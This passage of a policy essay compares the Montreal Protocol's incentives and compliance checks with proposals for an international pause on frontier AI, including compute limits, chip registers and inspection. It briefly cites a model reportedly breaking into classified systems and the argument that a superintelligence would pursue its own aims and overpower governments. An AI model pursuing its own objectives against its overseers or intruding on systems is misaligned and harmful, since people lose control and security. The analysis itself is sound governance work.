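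Sunstein concludes that the CFC case was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. He compares it with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Prominent estimates suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied, and it never joined. Britain, by contrast, was reluctant to limit CFCs but supported limits on greenhouse gases, as Orszag and Dinan (2008) recount in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Sunstein attributes this contrast, too, to what each government expected to gain or lose at home.

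Critics doubt that governments behave like this. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all and argued that other considerations may move governments. In *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentator at the conference where Sunstein presented his paper objected that national totals are a limited guide to political action. The dates partly support the critics. The EPA finished its analysis in August 1988, months after the Senate had approved the treaty, although earlier government studies had reached similar conclusions. The US government was also doing very little about CFCs in 1982, although Americans needed to protect their skin about as much then as they did later.

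The exact figures also depend on the discount rate. Sunstein notes that the analysis used a relatively low rate, which gives more weight to benefits in the distant future. But even if the analysis overstated the benefits of acting alone sixty-fold, they would still exceed the cost. The figures better explain why the United States found a strong treaty easy to keep than why it decided to seek one in 1987.

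Countries might have cut CFCs even without the treaty. Several, including the United States, had already acted on aerosols, and some cut faster than the treaty required. For the richest countries, self-interest may explain much of the reduction. It explains less about why China and India joined, since they held out until they were offered money. If the EPA's projections were even roughly right, the ozone layer could not have survived without the participation of the countries that needed persuading.

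### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for most of this period. In 1975 it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health, and began to look for substitutes. It wound that research down around 1980, as new rules became less likely. In September 1986 it backed an international limit and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Twenty days later, after the panel reported on ozone loss in the north, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

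James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), attribute the change to commercial strategy. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that earned DuPont only about 2 per cent of its revenue. A ban would push customers towards new, more expensive chemicals, which DuPont was better placed than most rivals to supply. On this view, the treaty succeeded because the biggest producer already had something else to sell. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson puts more weight on regulation. He argues that the prospect of firm limits set off a burst of innovation, which then made deeper cuts affordable.

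The availability of substitutes for CFCs varied by use. Spray cans had a cheap alternative, hydrocarbon propellants, in the 1970s. Chemists had long known of HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in most car air conditioners and many refrigerators, but nobody was making it on a large scale. Producers began joint toxicity tests only after the Montreal meeting, and the first commercial plants opened in 1990. Electronics firms, which had insisted that they needed CFC solvents, found that they could clean circuit boards with water or citrus-based products, or skip the cleaning.

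In 1987 industry had a few finished substitutes for CFCs and some promising candidates. The treaty turned the candidates into products by guaranteeing that they would have buyers, so it did more than sceptics acknowledge when they say that the substitutes already existed. But the negotiators did know roughly what would replace CFCs, and consumers kept their refrigerators throughout the transition.

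### How the parties check compliance

Every year each government reports its production, imports and exports of controlled substances to the Ozone Secretariat. A 1997 amendment also requires parties to license trade in them, and officials can compare one country's recorded exports with another's imports. The treaty has no inspectors who can enter a factory unannounced.

A committee of ten parties reviews countries that miss their targets. It usually first offers a plan and help, though the parties can also suspend a country's trading rights under the treaty. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFCs. The other parties restricted its exports while foreign donors paid to close its plants, and production ended in 2000. The procedure is still in regular use. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) records nine decisions under it at that year's meeting.

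National reports omit production that a government has missed or chosen to hide. But scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, which gives the parties a further safeguard that they did not have to negotiate. Researchers calculate how fast a gas should disappear from the atmosphere, compare that with their measurements, and infer how much someone is still emitting.

### The CFC-11 episode

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, since 2006, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have been falling ever faster. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues calculated in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.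 Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but the team concluded that leaks could not plausibly explain so large a rise and that somebody was probably making the gas again. The pattern in the measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

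Two stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, provided the air measurements that narrowed down the source. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*. They ran weather models backwards from the spikes in the readings to see where the polluted air had been. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no station nearby.

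The Chinese government inspected foam companies, shut down illegal plants and brought prosecutions. Two studies in 2021 found that global emissions had fallen again, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, which was about 18,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average. Eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall.

The episode is usually described as a success, with good reason. Outsiders caught a violation that the national reports had missed, and it largely stopped within about two years of exposure. But the violation had lasted some five years before anyone published evidence of it, and detection depended on the gas spreading around the world and on two stations happening to be in the right place.

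The parties have been slow to fill the gaps in monitoring. In November 2026 they discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but adopted no decision, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed a new mismatch between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and responded by encouraging voluntary data sharing and asking for more analysis. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

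### What has fallen by 99 per cent

PauseAI credits the treaty with cutting global emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99 per cent since 1986. The figure fits production and consumption, which the parties control and report, and the head of the Ozone Secretariat spoke similarly in November 2026 of phasing out 99.5 per cent of the substances. But it is too high for emissions. If the 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emitted in 2019 were only 1 per cent of the 1986 total, that total would have been over five million tonnes, far more than industry was making. CFC-11 emissions have fallen by roughly 85 per cent from their peak in the late 1980s.

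The difference arises because chemicals made decades ago are still escaping. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) mentions old building insulation and landfills as sources. PauseAI's error barely weakens its argument, because the treaty aimed to end production. But the atmosphere is recovering much more slowly than production fell. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen only about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

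An international scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists the full report for release at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the change to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. It estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels, and it still expects recovery later this century.

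A gap in the treaty may delay that recovery. The limits do not apply to ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material (feedstock) for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 per cent escapes. They calculate that these emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by around seven years. The parties discussed feedstocks in 2025 but could not agree on what to do, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

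## Whether the incentives and the checks carry over to AI

Armies had little use for blinding lasers, and few people wanted to clone themselves. Even the Montreal Protocol, which ended a profitable trade, only required the United States to do what was in its interest anyway. A sceptic can accept all three cases as successes and still object that no great power gave up something it badly wanted. On this view, frontier AI would be the first of these technologies to really test a government's restraint.

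### What states would give up

DuPont earned about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the replacements, whereas AI is the whole business of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A pause would leave its current models on sale, but investors who paid that much are presumably counting on better ones.

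The military appeal is just as clear. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of America's National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, offers this as a warning, but a defence ministry could equally take it as a reason to own the next such model before its rivals do.

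There is also no agreed substitute for the AI systems that a pause would prohibit, whereas the CFC negotiators knew roughly which chemicals would replace the old ones. The nearest equivalent for AI is the specialised system, built for a task such as diagnosing disease or driving a car, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement would continue to allow. Such systems might satisfy a hospital, but not a government that wants to be ahead of another, because a system that both may have gives neither an advantage.

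### The reply that nobody would gain

Miotti answers that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be no use to the state that built it, because it would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any government's security forces. So no country has an interest in building it or in anyone else doing so.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people who expect a country to defect are imagining a technology with a 95 per cent chance of making its creator rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might take that gamble, but they think the real odds are so much worse that building superintelligence amounts to suicide. They argue that leaders who understood this would comply with a treaty because they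 feared for their own lives.

If leaders were convinced of that, the size of the prize would hardly matter. But governments are choosing whether to allow the next model, which will probably be useful and may well be controllable, rather than whether to allow an uncontrollable superintelligence. A minister could agree with all of Miotti's essay and still approve the next model, reasoning that the dangerous one is some way off. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, and because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, their draft forbids both superintelligence and anything that would "materially advance" towards it.

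Yudkowsky and Soares also point to North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies. This shows that a reckless government may refrain from using a weapon when doing so would lead to its own destruction. But the example works against them, because an AI pause has to stop governments from building the technology, and North Korea did build its weapons. Miotti's remark that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945 has the same weakness, since it is also about use.

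### A numerical illustration

The dispute depends heavily on beliefs about the chance of disaster. Suppose a state that builds advanced AI gains G if all goes well and loses L if there is a disaster, both measured against a world where nobody builds. If the chance of disaster is p, the average payoff from building is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when p is below G/(G + L).

Suppose disaster would be nine times as bad as success would be good, so that L = 9G. Building is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects to gain half of G by building, and one that puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose G. Neither is irrational. Governments can also disagree about L. One that puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent expects to lose by building only if it thinks disaster would be more than nineteen times as bad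 as success would be good.

Experts disagree about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is as high as 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more, while most put it lower. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and continues to build AI.

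Part of the explanation may be that others are building too. Take the government that believes in a 20 per cent risk, and give it one rival. Assume that two competing projects are no more dangerous than one and that they split the gain equally. The government's expected results are then:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Government abstains** | 0 | −1.8G |
| **Government builds** | −1.0G | −1.4G |

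The government should abstain if the rival does. If the rival builds, the government should build too, because abstaining would leave it exposed to the same disaster without a share of the benefits. Both would still be better off if neither built. But if a second project raised the risk from 20 per cent to more than about 24 per cent, abstaining would be better even against a rival that builds.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. It differs from the CFC case, where the United States did best to cut its use whatever others did, and from a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that trusts its rival to abstain has no reason to cheat. A treaty with good checks could be enough for governments with these beliefs, but not for a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent, since building is its better choice in both columns.

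So the reply by Miotti, Yudkowsky and Soares is correct about governments that share their view of the danger, but at present few do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Miotti sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". CFCs offer some hope, since governments agreed to end them once measurements had shown the damage. But the ozone hole was partial and reversible, whereas an equally convincing demonstration that AI can escape control might come too late to act on.

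Yudkowsky and Soares would use pressure and, if necessary, military force against states that remain unconvinced. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. A coalition of great powers could probably deter a small country this way, but it could not safely do the same to the United States or China, whose agreement a pause needs most.

### How far behind China is

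The table is based on the assumption that a rival is close enough to matter. PauseAI disputes this, arguing that an American ban would be enough because the rest of the world is far behind. That no longer fairly describes AI models, if it ever did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In November 2026 Alibaba launched a model that it says rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

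China is much further behind in compute, the chips and processing capacity AI depends on. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese companies might therefore take longer to move beyond the present frontier than they have taken to follow others to it. An American ban could then delay progress beyond the frontier by more than seven months, but nobody has shown that the delay would last for the years a pause is meant to provide.

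### What inspectors could check

The laser protocol and the cloning bans had no international inspections, and they lasted because hardly anyone was tempted to break them. The Montreal Protocol relied on national reports, backed up by measurements of the air. The temptation to break an AI pause would be much stronger, and air measurements can't show what a data centre's chips are computing. A pause would therefore need closer checks than any of the three precedents had.

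States have accepted intrusive checks when they were frightened enough. Finke observes that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a then-unprecedented degree of outside control, by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. The agency now monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Scher and colleagues take most of their models for verification from nuclear agreements like this one.

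They think AI can be checked mainly because of the hardware. PauseAI's point about Nvidia, TSMC and ASML is part of this argument. Scher and colleagues add that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and that two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips require, though they note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Miotti says they use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

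The draft agreement would use this hardware to limit training, the computation that produces a model. It sets the limits by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it; approved techniques only |
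| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

Developers could not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to further train existing models. The upper limit is deliberately strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many operations.

To enforce these limits, governments would gather AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days, and inspectors could watch how the owners used them there. The rule would cover any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. People could keep using existing models.

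The figure of sixteen chips comes from a calculation that, at a realistic but optimistic speed, sixteen H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Small unmonitored groups of chips are therefore of little use to a cheat. Larger hidden groups are the main difficulty, because 1,000 chips running at the same speed would pass the prohibited limit in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

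One such breach would not produce a superintelligence, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous in 2025. But a government could cheat by hiding chips from its own official count, and Scher and colleagues accept that consolidating chips may not be enough to expose this. They would add spying, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

### Copies, algorithms and definitions

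When China shut its illegal CFC-11 plants, emissions fell, but closing a data centre would not remove the models already trained there, because a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using openly released models. Inspectors therefore have to catch prohibited training before it produces a dangerous model. After that, they would have to watch what people do with models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

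This part of the draft is out of date. In August 2025 the draft said that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos back from wide release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. A pause that began now would have to deal with models that are already dangerous to run, and possibly with models that can help design their successors.

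Better algorithms threaten verification more gradually. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years from now, and sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

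A cap on compute would therefore slow AI without stopping it, as Finke also says. That is why the draft agreement bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. Yet they admit that an entirely different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. A research ban is also far harder to check than a cap on compute, and none of the three precedents restricted research so broadly.

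CFC-11 is the same molecule everywhere and a laboratory can identify it, but nobody has a comparable test for a dangerous level of intelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft instead limits the computing operations used in training, which inspectors can count. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so that nobody has to prove intent.

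A limit on operations has to fall as algorithms improve. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the reduction would last only thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a reduction that the checks depended on, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote a lone objector.

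### How long the checks would work

Miotti concedes that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become so small that "monitoring is rendered impossible", and concludes that governments should act soon. That follows if a treaty would slow the fall in resources needed, for example by restricting research. If it would not, a pause could last only until monitoring failed, and Scher and colleagues think one may have to last for decades. A pause that long would depend on their proposed research ban, which is the hardest part of their plan to verify.

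Finke is less optimistic about enforcement. He assumes that members could not switch off each other's AI, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. It is uncertain how much a damaged reputation would matter, since a country with advanced AI might no longer gain much from trade with countries that lack it.

A pause would also have to end well. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on arms and the environment, including the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the agreement altogether. He recommends a pause of fixed length, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. But if companies expected the limits to lapse, they could spend the pause preparing to race.

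He would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose that figure because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider built one. A country that broke the agreement openly might be ready to train just as quickly.

### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026 the CCW, the forum that had banned blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. By the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 members.

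The conference did not open treaty negotiations. On its first day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist, and under the consensus rule either could block a decision. The fullest account of the closed sessions is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. According to this account, the two countries weakened the text over several days, and in the early hours of Saturday Russia still rejected the word "negotiate". Delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

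States agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 without settling whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, also welcomed it (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026), which had done much to prepare the laser ban, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

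The result fits Crootof's warning that states would give up autonomous weapons less readily than blinding lasers, but it is only partial evidence about a pause on frontier AI because the two cases differ. An autonomous weapon is useful to the army that controls it, so the argument that nobody would gain does not apply to it. According to activists, some armed forces have already used drones that choose their own targets, which makes a pre-emptive ban harder. And the draft agreement on superintelligence would start with the United States and China instead of waiting for consensus among 128 states.

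The American objection is harder to set aside, because a pause could begin without Russia but not without the United States. Washington's position can change, as it did on blinding lasers in 1995, but the Pentagon had little use for those lasers and expects more from AI.
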